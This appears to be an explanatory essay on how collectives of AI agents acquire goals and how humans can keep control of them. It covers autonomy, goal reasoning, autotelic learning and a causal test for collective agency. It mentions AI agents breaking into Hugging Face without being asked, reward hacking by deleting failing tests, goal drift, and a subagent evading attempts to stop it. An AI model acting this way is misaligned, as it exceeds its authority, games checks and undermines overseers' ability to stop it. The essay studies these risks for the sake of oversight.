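# Goal-setting in collectives of AI agents and how humans can keep control of it

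## What shared-intelligence systems are

A shared-intelligence system is a group of agents, sometimes including people, that solves problems jointly by pooling beliefs, memory or messages. A ship's crew is one example. Most current interest is in software, because AI companies now run hundreds or thousands of copies of a program on one task and let them write to each other. Such a group may solve problems that no member could solve alone, but it can also come to pursue aims that nobody gave it. This raises the practical questions of where a group's aims come from and how people can direct, watch and stop it.

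### Basic terms

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and uses it to choose actions. People and chess programs are both agents. A language-model agent is built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. By itself, the model only responds to the text it is given. It becomes an agent when other software gives it an instruction and runs it in a loop, where it chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a command, receives the result, and chooses again until the work is done.

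Engineers call the software around a model the harness. In *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), the harness runs the tools, assembles the text given to the model and ends the session. Where there are several agents, it also determines when each one acts and what information each receives, so whoever writes the harness decides much of this in advance.

A goal, in the sense that helps to predict behaviour, is an outcome that a system keeps working towards as circumstances change. If an agent tries one way of repairing a program, fails, and tries another, "repairing the program" is a good description of its goal. This does not imply that the software wants things as a person does. Alignment is how well the goals a system pursues match the goals that the people responsible for it intend.

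Those people usually include the agent's principal, the person or body it acts for and whose instructions it should follow. The word comes from law and economics, where someone selling a house is the principal and the estate agent acts for her. An email from a stranger may also contain instructions, but an agent that reads it should not follow them, because the stranger is not its principal.

An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task and hands the parts to other agents, its subagents. According to Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both now offer ready-made systems in which a lead agent starts the subagents and assembles their results. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 can plan a task and start hundreds of parallel subagents in a single session, for jobs such as migrating a codebase of hundreds of thousands of lines. In such a session,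 the user may type one instruction, and the orchestrator writes the hundreds of instructions that the subagents work from.

### Where the phrase comes from

In *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022), the neuroscientist Karl Friston, Ramstead and colleagues called the end point of a research programme "shared intelligence", meaning a network of people and machines that make sense of the world together. The programme is based on active inference, a theory that an agent perceives, learns and acts to gather evidence for its own model of the world. The theory includes its own mathematics for passing beliefs between agents.

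In an example from Friston and colleagues, you are locked in a large dark room. You feel a tail, then some legs, then a trunk, and conclude that you are in there with an elephant. If five friends are in the room with you, all calling out what they touch, the six of you reach that conclusion much sooner. Friston and colleagues say the group is not quite one brain with twelve hands, because pooling beliefs requires shared concepts. Each of you must already know what a trunk, a leg and a tail are, and have words for them, to understand the others' reports.

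Everyone who wrote the paper lists the research laboratory of VERSES, a company with a product, as an affiliation. The company's *Research Roadmap* makes shared intelligence the last of five stages. Stage S0 is present-day AI, including deep learning. An S1 system acts on beliefs about what its actions will lead it to sense, and an S2 system plans by considering what it will come to know. An S3 system can take the perspective of its users. S4, Shared Intelligence, is the collective that would form when many S3 systems interact with one another and with people. The company calls S4 "our north star" and suggests that it might count as a version of artificial superintelligence. The page ends with a notice that the roadmap does not commit the company to future product features, and the roadmap is best read as a statement of the company's ambition.

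By this count, no group of language-model agents qualifies, whatever its size, because language models are deep learning, which is at S0. The original sense is therefore too narrow for the systems that now exist. In the wider sense, a group qualifies if its problem-solving depends on what its members pool, regardless of how each member works inside. This would include Friston's ecosystem if anyone built one. It also includes what journalists call a swarm, which CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts* defines as a group of AIs that work together towards a shared goal.

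### What the members share

Agents can share beliefs. Drivers at a crossroads all believe that red means stop, and each relies on the others believing it, so they get through without talking. The elephant party ends the same way, with everyone in the room believing in the elephant.

They can also have a common store of messages or files. A shopping list on the fridge works this way. Whoever finishes the milk writes it down, and whoever goes to the shop reads it, even if the two never meet and neither remembers anything. Much of what software agents do together works the same way. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, told CBS News that a swarm "leaves notes for the next agent". The store outlasts any single agent's session, and people can read it too, though someone has to check it.

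The third possibility is that the agents share weights, the numbers inside a model that are set during training and determine how it responds. Two agents with the same weights are copies of one model, so they tend to make the same mistakes even without communicating, just as pupils who learn from the same faulty textbook make the same mistake in separate exam rooms. The effect is stronger for copies of a model than for pupils.

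Copies of the same model don't form a shared-intelligence system unless they exchange information. When a thousand people put separate questions to the same chatbot, a thousand copies run, but nothing passes between them. If the copies can communicate, for example through a message board, their common weights start to matter. They should find each other's notes easy to follow, but they are also apt to find the same argument convincing, whether or not it is any good. The newsletter Understanding AI names groupthink as a danger of swarms, which OpenAI and others build mostly from clones.

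There is disagreement about whether collectives should be built from interchangeable agents. Friston and colleagues reject ant colonies, whose members are mostly replaceable copies of one another, as a model for the kind of collective they have in mind. They argue that it can emerge only from agents who each know something the others don't. In a footnote, they describe copies of large pre-trained models as "not obviously relevant" to communication between agents. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, used a beehive to explain swarms to CBS News, and the hive is closer than Friston's model to what companies have built so far.

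### What more agents add

The simplest reason to use many agents is to save time. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, explained in an interview (Patel, 2026, *Noam Brown*) that current models do better the longer they work on a question, but nobody wants to wait three years for an answer. Users therefore run many agents in parallel, much as a founder hires a team. Brown acknowledges that this is less efficient than one long effort, because no single agent has the whole context. Splitting the work also gets around the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. Models had to learn to work this way. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI now sometimes trains them among other agents, with tools for messaging, and Brown said that earlier models, which had learned to think alone, lost track of what they were doing when messages from other agents arrived.

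The largest public example dates from September 2026. OpenAI had heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize, and on September 1 it set an unreleased model to work on the remaining ones. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort used roughly 10,000 agents and cost "millions of dollars". OpenAI says that about 88 hours after the first agents started, one group of them had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. Translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, took another 17 hours. Mathematicians outside the company had not yet reviewed the paper when TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics'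 hardest* (2026) covered the announcement.

The Navier–Stokes effort used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. The 10,000 agents averaged about 270 messages each, or about three an hour. They mostly worked and sent messages only occasionally, using nearly 50,000 tokens for every message. OpenAI's staff also pushed different groups towards different approaches, then used the company's coding tool Codex to gather each group's best ideas and wrote them into new prompts.

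Brown credits the result mostly to a very powerful model, not to the number of agents. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said, as Understanding AI reports. He added that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but that OpenAI did not know because runs of this size cost too much to repeat for comparison. Brown works on multi-agent systems, so he had reason to claim more for them, but he also works for the company that trained the model. Some outside evidence supports him. The night before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge announced solutions to three closely related problems, using what Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* describes as the same broad approach. Buckmaster presented this as what a mathematician and a language model can now do in a month.

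Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the company's tests of that model, provides more controlled evidence. According to Understanding AI's summary of the multi-agent results, the biggest improvement came between one agent and ten, and further agents added much less. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when given more time. Adding agents beyond the first ten therefore mainly increased speed.

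Economists use a parameter, λ, to measure how much people working in parallel interfere with each other. In the usual form of the model, *n* workers get as much done as *n* to the power λ workers would without interference. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in line with estimates for human teams. A hundred agents would then do the work of about 10 to 25 perfectly coordinated ones.

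It is still unclear whether a team can do something that a single agent never could. A fair comparison is difficult because a team uses more computing than one agent, and one agent would also improve with more computing. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen* (2026) fixes the number of calls to the model and compares a three-role team with a single agent on 134 simulated household tasks. The difference in their results was within noise, and the team still only tied when it had two to three times the computing. In Vals AI's trial, which had agents build software, teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and only one of the differences in score was statistically significant. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) reports better results for teams, which beat single agents, but the gains were largest on the easy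 tasks. Those teams also took longer to finish, which weakens the argument that teams are faster.

A September 17 paper by scientists at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley suggests the opposite. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, teams scored higher than individual agents on certain benchmarks even when the individuals had plenty of time and resources, and only the team finished one of the tasks. If that result holds up, the team has an emergent capability in the strict sense, one that no member has alone. But this is only one task, and the newsletter treats the question as open. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents can check their progress along the way, which may explain some of the conflict with the household task results.

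Letting agents communicate doesn't always help either. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that, at the same spend, agents that communicated did 13% better than agents that didn't on one problem and slightly worse on another, and progress still leveled off.

Many small teams of agents may work better than one large team. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compares lone agents, one large team, and many small teams whose best result counts. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten attempts lands on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. Lone agents provide many attempts but have a low mean score, while one large team provides only a single attempt, however good. Small teams have a higher mean than lone agents and provide more attempts than one large team. They beat both alternatives, but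 the larger teams were tested on only four tasks, at most five times per size. The method also needs a reliable way to tell which team did best.

If most of the benefit arrives by the tenth agent, questions about control apply to routine coding with a handful of subagents as well as to swarms of 10,000. In the Navier–Stokes run, people chose the problem, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, though some of the later prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results. Two months earlier, other OpenAI agents had divided up the work of breaking into the AI company Hugging Face, which no one had asked them to do. People write the goals of the individual agents, but that leaves open who sets the goal of the collective.

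## What it means for a system to set its own goals

An agent can set its own goals in several senses, some of them ordinary. Suppose you ask a software agent to book you a train to Lyon for a meeting on Friday. It picks a website to buy from, which is a choice of means to its assigned goal, the outcome its principal told it to bring about. The website sells only to account holders, so the agent takes on the subgoal of creating an account. Another traveller's agent asks for help getting two seats together, and yours adopts that agent's goal. Then a strike stops the trains, so your agent changes the assigned goal and arranges for you to attend the meeting by video. Finally, it starts compiling a history of French railways, which is unrelated to your meeting and which nobody wanted.

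These cases can be roughly ordered by how far the goal has moved from the instruction, from choosing a website to pursuing a goal for its own sake. A generated goal is one that an agent adopts although nobody assigned it, so creating the account already counts. A goal further from the instruction isn't necessarily more dangerous. The railway history would waste some electricity, whereas an agent that took over a stranger's account to get past the login page would do real harm while still pursuing only a subgoal.

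### Where researchers place autonomy

Setting one's own goals is usually called autonomy, but engineers also use the word for working unattended. *Autonomy*, by Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, distinguishes the two. Independence comes in degrees, and people can adjust it, much as an employer gives a new employee more freedom as trust grows. By this measure, if the booking agent bought the ticket without phoning you, it could be highly autonomous and still be on the bottom rung. But Luck and colleagues treat the ability to generate goals as all-or-nothing.

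The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi drew a similar line between executive and motivational autonomy in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995). An agent with only executive autonomy is free in how it carries out a goal, which covers the two lowest rungs. In *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011), he called the complete form of autonomy "goal-autonomy", which means having goals of one's own.

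A system can adopt someone else's goal and still set its own goals, depending on how it came to adopt that goal. If a designer writes the goal in from outside, the system has no real choice. But an agent may also adopt your goal because it has its own motive to do so. Castelfranchi quotes Adam Smith on the baker, who provides your dinner out of regard for his own interest. The baker has adopted your goal and remains fully autonomous. An agent built this way would be difficult to rely on, since it would book your train only if that served its own interests. Current language-model agents tend to have the opposite problem, because they may follow instructions in any email they read.

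*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) formally defines autonomy as the highest level in a hierarchy that starts with objects. An object has attributes and can perform actions. An agent is an object with at least one goal, which may be somebody else's, so a cup sitting unused on a table is only an object but becomes your agent when you use it to hold coffee. An autonomous agent also has motivations. The definition includes them because agents pass goals to one another, and those goals must originate somewhere. A motivation is a desire or preference that can give rise to goals but doesn't itself describe a state of the world. For example, greed may produce the goal of robbing a bank.

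Luck and d'Inverno also describe a factory robot whose motivations are achievement (fixing tyres onto cars), hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation (not breaking down). When its battery runs low, the robot drops the goal of attaching a tyre and generates the goal of recharging. They call the robot autonomous because nobody imposed that goal. But recharging might be merely a subgoal of fitting tyres, since the robot can't fit them with a flat battery. You could tell only by watching what the robot did once there were no more cars. If it recharged only in order to work, it would let the battery run down, whereas a robot with a separate motivation to keep its power up would go back to the charger.

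Recent authors still disagree about what makes a system autonomous. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Active Inference* that an action performed on another's behalf is not fully autonomous, because it conforms to the other's beliefs and desires. By that standard, nothing the booking agent did for you was fully autonomous. They also object to ranking systems on a single scale of autonomy, since a robot may navigate by itself and still rely on people to set its goals. The ladder avoids this objection because it ranks systems only by where their goals come from.

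In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis (2026) ties autonomy to the range of goals an agent can pursue. A car that can overtake and handle intersections is more autonomous than one that only keeps to its lane. Neither car decides where to go, so an agent can become much more autonomous in this sense while still choosing only subgoals. A company that calls its product autonomous may be using the word only in this sense.

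### Changing an assigned goal

Goal reasoning is the study of agents that deliberate about their objectives and select them. *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018) explains that such agents are useful when an operator is not always available to choose the goals and designers cannot list the right goal for every possible situation. An underwater vehicle, for example, may be out of contact for weeks in water full of currents and fishing nets.

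Aha uses a formal model from the researcher Michael Cox, in which the function β(*s*, *g*) = *g′* takes the current state *s* and the current goal *g* and returns a goal *g′*. If *g′* is the same as *g*, the agent keeps pursuing its current goal. A simple design called goal-driven autonomy computes the new goal in four steps. For example, when a vehicle is surveying the seabed, its planner has already produced a list of actions and the expected result of each.

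1. The agent compares what it observes with what it expected. It should have moved 100 metres and has moved 10.
2. It looks for an explanation, and settles on a fishing net around the propeller.
3. It formulates a goal that fits the explanation, which is to get free of the net.
4. It decides which goal to pursue now. The survey goes on a list of pending goals, and the planner starts on the net.

Aha's group tested a more elaborate version in simulated air combat, with four aircraft on each side. It won 165 of 200 trials and lost 5 against a controller written by experts. It won 127 times and lost 50 against a version of itself with every main component simplified, including the one that manages goals. The simplified version did much better than the experts' controller, which suggests that a good part of the first margin came from something other than changing goals. Still, the ability to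 change goals seems to have helped, at least in a simulation that the group set up itself.

Most of these agents change an assigned goal only with permission. They follow the operator's commands, and when the operator is out of reach, they consider only alternatives that fit what the operator intended. Aha still calls goal reasoning "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained". He also sees a use for "rebel agents", which would object to or refuse a command, for instance because they have information the operator lacks.

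It can be hard to tell whether an agent has changed its goal or only found a new subgoal. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) presents a design in which a single planning method both works out how to achieve goals and formulates new ones by breaking down higher-level objectives, so every new goal is part of a larger one. The video call is likewise another means to your goal if you wanted to take part in the meeting, but it replaces your goal if you wanted to see Lyon. The agent had to guess which you intended from one sentence.

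### Goals for their own sake

The clearest designs for the top rung come from research on how machines could learn as children do, by inventing problems and working on them. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) calls such agents autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end". They build on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to obtain more of a numerical reward. Normally an engineer decides what earns the reward, but an autotelic agent has to supply both the problem and the reward itself.

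Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair, *g* = (*z*, *R*). The first part, *z*, is a compact description of the goal, such as a position in a maze, a picture or the phrase "find a red object". The second, *R*, is a function that measures progress towards the goal, which the agent needs in order to tell whether it has succeeded.

Learning then runs in a loop. For example, an agent might control a robot arm at a table with some blocks. The agent draws a goal, such as "put the red block on the blue one", from a probability distribution over the goals it can represent. Its policy, the function that chooses its actions, takes in the goal and the positions of the blocks, and moves the arm. After the attempt, the agent scores itself using its own test. It uses the score to adjust the policy so that actions that worked become more likely when the same goal comes up again, and then draws another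 goal.

An agent would learn nothing if it picked only goals it could already achieve, and it might also learn nothing if it picked only goals it couldn't. One solution is to choose goals by learning progress, the recent change in how often the agent succeeds at each one. Suppose that, after some practice, its success rate has risen from 0.2 to 0.5 at stacking two blocks, but has stayed at 0.9 at touching a block and at 0 at stacking ten. Its learning progress is 0.3 on stacking two blocks and 0 on the other goals, so it practises stacking two. The agent can therefore skip goals it has mastered and goals that are still too hard without anyone labelling them.

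Once the agent can reliably stack two blocks, its progress on that goal falls to zero as well. By then it may be ready to learn to stack three. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu and Yuan, 2022) describes the result as a self-made curriculum that moves from easier goals to harder ones. Under this simple rule, however, an agent that never attempts ten blocks will never notice that it has become able to stack them. A designer can fix this by making some choices random. If one attempt in five goes to a goal picked at random from the three, and the rest go to stacking two blocks, then stacking two blocks gets about 87% of the practice and each of the other goals gets about 7%.

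*Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) studies two such agents in a shared environment. Each has its own goal distribution, policy and reward function, and they exchange messages that help them coordinate which goals to choose. Together they form a small collective in which no person picks the goal of any given attempt.

An engineer still chose the learning-progress rule and the form in which the agent describes goals, so one could say that stacking blocks is a subgoal of the assigned goal "learn many skills". By the same argument, every human goal would be a subgoal of evolution, since natural selection gave people the drives their goals come from. It's more useful to ask what would make the agent drop a goal. If it keeps working on the railway history when doing so serves none of its other aims, the history counts as a goal for its own sake.

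### New goals for a whole system

Sifakis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks*, ask what happens when many agents have to serve one system. All of them except Sifakis work at the telecommunications company Huawei, and their system is a communications network that would run without human operators. They distinguish three levels of collective intelligence:

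- At the lowest level, the agents can work side by side without preventing one another from achieving their goals.
- At the middle level, they coordinate to achieve goals that people have defined in advance for the whole system, such as repairing itself after a fault.
- At the highest level, the system creates new global goals as its surroundings change.

Sifakis and colleagues reserve the highest level for human organisations, a judgement about the state of the art in 2025. How well it holds depends on what counts as a new goal. Aha's group had already built a program that formulated goals, such as surveying an airport, for a team of two simulated vehicles after a disaster, and revised them when the vehicles fell behind. But this one central program did the reasoning, and it took its goals from a network that a human expert had drawn up. Most work on goal reasoning has likewise dealt with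 single agents or centrally coordinated groups, according to *Towards Using Promises for Multi-Agent Cooperation in Goal Reasoning* (2022).

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still describes AI systems as mostly reactive, driven by prompts, predefined objectives or reward functions. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run fits that description and belongs at the middle level, since people chose the problem. The break-in at Hugging Face fits less well, because the agents had an aim that no one had assigned. If that aim belonged to the group as a whole, which needs a separate test, then software has created a new global goal.

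Sifakis's own 2026 article rates machines no higher than the earlier one did. It says today's agents can reserve a restaurant table or summarise a document, which badly understates what they can do on a computer, as the mathematics shows. But his main concern is with machines in the physical world, where he wants a failure rate of about one in a hundred million hours. His earlier claim looks sounder as a statement about usefulness. When a company's board decides to enter a new market, it has some way to weigh the new goal against the old ones and to answer for the choice. The break-in is no evidence that a group of agents can do that, but it does count against the view that only people create new group goals.

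### Hard cases

In reward hacking, an agent gets a high score in a way that the score's designers didn't intend. Say a programmer asks an agent to repair a program, and the agent deletes the tests that the program was failing. Colas's definition splits a goal into a description and a check for whether the goal has been met. Here the description was "the program works" and the check was "no test fails", so the agent passed the check without repairing the program.

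Suppose an agent asked to repair a program deletes the failing tests instead. If training rewarded it for passing tests, that may have been its goal all along, and deleting them was a means to it, even if the programmer sees a changed goal. Varying the circumstances can help show which goal the agent was pursuing. If it repairs programs properly only when it cannot take a shortcut, "get the tests to pass" predicts its behaviour better than "repair the program" does. Either way, the behaviour can be explained without assuming that the agent pursued a goal for its own sake. The people who wrote the score supplied the wrong goal, and the agent added a subgoal, editing the test files, that was outside its scope, the set of actions and aims it had authority to pursue. An autotelic agent, which sets its own goals, can have the same fault, but the fault is harder to see because the agent may have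 learned its own test of success, and nobody else may ever check that test.

Goal drift is a gradual change in what an agent pursues over a long run. For example, an agent might be assigned to keep a company's website fast at a reasonable cost. After a week of complaints about the bills, it might write "keep costs down" in its notes, and after a month it might be switching off servers at lunchtime. The goal has changed, but the agent never selected a new one. In Cox's model, the new goal *g′* is a separate output, which an operator can log and inspect. A language-model agent may have no such output, only an instruction at the top of a text that keeps getting longer.

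*A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* lists drift among the weaknesses of current agents, along with distractions from the environment and errors that build up over long interactions. It also names inherited goal drift. In a group that works from shared notes, one agent could inherit another's drift, because an agent that takes over a job continues from the goal as the notes describe it. If each handover had a 1% chance of distorting the goal, and nobody corrected it, the goal would have only about a 37% chance of surviving 100 handovers intact. Luck and d'Inverno wouldn't call this autonomy, since no motivation produced the new goal, but the drift could still take down a company's website.

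A subgoal can also persist after it has stopped serving its purpose. Your booking agent might have started a subagent to check ticket prices every hour, and the subagent is still checking three weeks after the meeting. On Castelfranchi's account this shouldn't happen, because a means takes its value from its end, and an agent keeps an adopted goal only as long as it believes the other agent still has that goal. But the booking agent may never have told the subagent about the meeting. If its whole instruction was "check prices every hour", the fault is in the instruction, because the subagent is doing exactly what it was told.

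But if you told the subagent that the trip was over and it kept checking, or found a way around your attempts to stop it, the subgoal would have become an end in itself. Castelfranchi lists this change from means to end among the ways people acquire new ultimate goals. For example, someone who starts saving for a house may come to value saving for its own sake. Persistence alone is weak evidence of such a change, because some goals should never finish. Sifakis calls these invariant goals and gives the example of a car that must never collide with anything.

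### Whether a language model has goals at all

A sceptic could accept the ladder for people and still say that a language model's "goal" is only a description in an observer's mind. Work by several of the same authors supports this. Luck and d'Inverno say that the coffee cup satisfies a goal but doesn't possess one. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) proposes a way for programs that follow rules and have no goals to discover that their behaviour could be explained as if they had goals. Colas and colleagues use a definition from psychology in which a goal is a mental representation of a future object that the organism is committed to approach or avoid.

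In *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, Castelfranchi likewise calls behaviour goal-directed only if it involves an internal representation. Without one, behaviour may have only a function, which he explains as an effect that reinforces the behaviour that produced it, usually without anyone intending or understanding the effect. Language model training is uncomfortably similar, because it strengthens whatever behaviour scored well and can do so whether or not the model represents the outcome.

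Describing a system as having a goal predicts more about some systems than others. Saying that a coffee cup has the goal of storing coffee doesn't help predict what it will do: if you knock it over, it stays over. But if an agent is repairing a program, someone who knows its goal can predict that it will try again after a first attempt fails, and could hardly have worked that out from the billions of numbers inside the model. Such predictions can also be wrong, as they are in reward hacking, so an observer can't ascribe any goal she likes. Many language-model agents also write down a plan before they act. The plan represents a goal in a plain sense, but it explains the agent's behaviour only if changing the plan would change what the agent does.

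The objection is stronger at the top of the ladder. The claim that an agent pursues something for its own sake is about what the goal depends on, and two agents may behave alike for months while their goals depend on different things. Sifakis argues that intentions can't be read from behaviour, and that identifying them requires access to an agent's knowledge and reasoning. Wilson and colleagues favour active-inference agents partly because their preferences are explicit quantities in their models, which an engineer can look up. Engineers can't look up a language model's preferences in that way. A partial substitute is to take away the supposed reason for a goal and see whether the goal survives, as with the robot that has run out of cars.

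People can do much to control AI agents without settling whether the agents want anything. An engineer who sees an agent trying one password after another on a stranger's account knows enough to stop it.

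## When a group of agents has a goal of its own

No person gave OpenAI's agents the aim of breaking into Hugging Face, but that doesn't show whether the aim belonged to the group or only to its members. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes a group's emergent capabilities from its emergent goals, which are what the group as a whole is working towards, even if no member has those goals.

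One example is a termite colony building a mound. A single termite can't build one, so mound-building is an emergent capability of the colony. It would also be odd to say that a single termite has the goal of building a mound, but attributing that goal to the colony lets you predict much of what it does. If you break a hole in the mound, you can expect the colony to repair it.

A group can be capable of something without having it as a goal. Programs that separately plan experiments, predict how molecules behave and synthesise chemicals might together be able to design a new poison, but do nothing until somebody asks them to. A group can also have a goal it is unable to achieve. For example, a committee might work for years towards building a bridge and never manage to build it.

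Hammond and colleagues ascribe a goal to a group only when doing so helps to predict its behaviour, an approach they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The approach can be hard to apply. In another of their examples, each moderation bot on a social network tries only to raise engagement or filter out unwelcome posts, but together the bots steadily shift users' political views. The shift could be a goal of the group or a side effect. To find out, someone would have to change the circumstances, for example by making posts from the other political side the more engaging ones. If the bots then pushed users the other way, the shift was a side effect of trying to raise engagement. If they found new ways to push users in the old direction, it would make sense to call it a goal.

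In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no group of advanced AI agents that acted as a single agent, and they called the discussion "quite speculative".

### A causal test

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) turns Dennett's idea into something one can calculate. It starts from a causal game, a diagram of decisions, chance events and payoffs, with arrows for what affects what. Each item in the diagram has a mechanism, the rule that determines its value. The mechanism for a chance event might be the odds of rain, and the mechanism for a decision is the agent's policy. Policies can depend on other mechanisms. For example, you are more likely to make a habit of carrying an umbrella in a city where it often rains.

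Goals enter as utility functions, which give every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A rationality relation then lists, for every context, the policies that a rational agent with that utility could follow. The context, *c*, is the state of all the other mechanisms. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly use the best-response relation, which allows only the policies with the highest expected utility:

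*R*(*c*) = the policies *s* that maximise E[*U* | *s*, *c*]

An agent is any part of the game whose policy satisfies the relation in every context, including contexts that never come up in practice.

This definition is too broad. If the utility is 5 whatever happens, every policy is a best response, so even a brick counts as a perfectly rational agent. Nobody could prove that claim false, but it doesn't help anyone predict what the brick will do. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent, which must follow different policies in at least two contexts. An ordinary thermostat doesn't qualify, because it always follows the same rule, switching the heating on when the room is cold. If someone rewired the radiator so that "on" made the room colder, the thermostat would keep switching it on, whereas a person would soon stop.

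To test a group, one replaces it with a single decision-maker and checks whether this simpler model still gives the right answers. Economists do something similar when they treat a household as one shopper. In a detailed model, two people with different tastes argue about what to buy. In the simple model, there is one shopper with one set of tastes. If coffee gets dearer, you can work out how the argument goes and add up the shopping basket, or you can give the new price to the single shopper and see what it buys. The simple model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one if the two baskets match for every change it is supposed to cover:

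P(τ(*V*) after change *y*) = P(*W* after change ω(*y*))

Here *V* is what happens in the detailed model, τ summarizes it in the simple model's terms, *W* is what happens in the simple model, and ω translates the change. If the simple model is valid and its single shopper is a non-trivial agent, the household is a collective agent in an informative sense. A model that fits last year's receipts perfectly can still fail when prices change, so a good fit doesn't show that it's valid.

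### Goals that no member has, and shared goals that aren't the group's

Many reinforcement-learning systems consist of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. Training pushes the actor towards the actions the critic rates highest and the critic towards accurate predictions. Neither maximises reward, because by the standards they are trained on, a critic does just as well by correctly predicting a low reward as a high one, and an actor does very well with a critic that overrates everything.

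Jørgensen and colleagues analyse a version with a single step and two actions. Suppose that going left leads to a good state 20% of the time and going right leads there 80% of the time. The good state brings a reward 90% of the time, and the bad state 10%. An accurate critic rates left at 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 and right at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the actor goes right. If someone swaps the rewards of the two states, the critic's ratings swap too, and the actor goes left. They prove that the pair picks the action with the highest expected reward for any choice of these probabilities, so a single agent that maximises reward is a valid model of the pair. The goal depends on both parts, because if you froze the critic, the actor would keep going right wherever the rewards were.

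Engineers build actor-critic systems to maximise reward, so this collective goal doesn't surprise them. But someone who checked the actor and the critic separately, using a standard method for reading incentives off a causal diagram, would find no sign that either has an incentive to influence the state, although the whole system clearly has one.

Two agents can also share a goal without forming a collective agent. Suppose two colleagues score 2 points if both use a new program, 1 point if both use the old one, and nothing if they use different ones. If both are using the old program, each has reason to stay with it, because switching alone would lose the point. A single agent choosing for both would switch them to the new program, so treating the pair as one agent that maximises points would lead to wrong predictions. But if each colleague chose on the assumption that the other would adapt,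 both would switch, and the pair would count as one agent. Whether a group has a goal can therefore depend on how its members reason about one another as well as on what they want. This could matter for copies of the same model, which may have good grounds to expect each other to reason alike, though Jørgensen and colleagues leave that for later work.

They also prove that a group is at most a trivial agent if every member follows a fixed policy whatever happens to the mechanisms around it, and if the simple model keeps all the information the members act on. For example, the thermostats in an office block are together no more of an agent than a single thermostat.

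The condition about information is needed because a crude summary can make a fixed rule look flexible. For example, a guard might admit people with red passes and turn away people with orange ones. An observer who records both colours as "warm" will see the guard admit most warm passes on a day when red is common and refuse most of them on a day when orange is common. The observer might well conclude that the guard had changed his policy.

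It is unclear whether this result is reassuring about language-model agents. A model's weights usually stay fixed while it works, so in one sense it follows a single rule from text to action. But the text can describe changes in the world, and an agent that reads that a radiator has been rewired may well use it differently. The agent's policy is therefore fixed if the modeller counts the text as an input, but looks flexible if she leaves it out.

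### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also tried their test on five simulated countries, with 1,000 citizens between them, that vote on how much to pollute. Each citizen benefits from her own country's pollution up to a point and suffers from the world's total:

*U* = *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

Here *q* is her country's pollution, *Q* is the world's, and *a*, *b* and *d* describe her tastes. The experimenters lowered citizens' taste for pollution by various amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and computed where the votes would settle if every citizen responded as well as possible to all the others. The simple model treats each country as a single agent with a utility function of the same form. The experimenters trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to predict how the country's tastes change when its citizens' tastes do, and tested it on another 500.

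The result depended heavily on how the countries voted. The errors below are totals for the five countries, and the baseline always predicts the pollution levels from before the change.

| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

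Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, citizens report their tastes, payments give them an incentive to be honest, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. The sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as each citizen's utility, so the country is exactly an agent, and the remaining error comes from the estimation. The median vote did almost as well, though no such guarantee was known for it.

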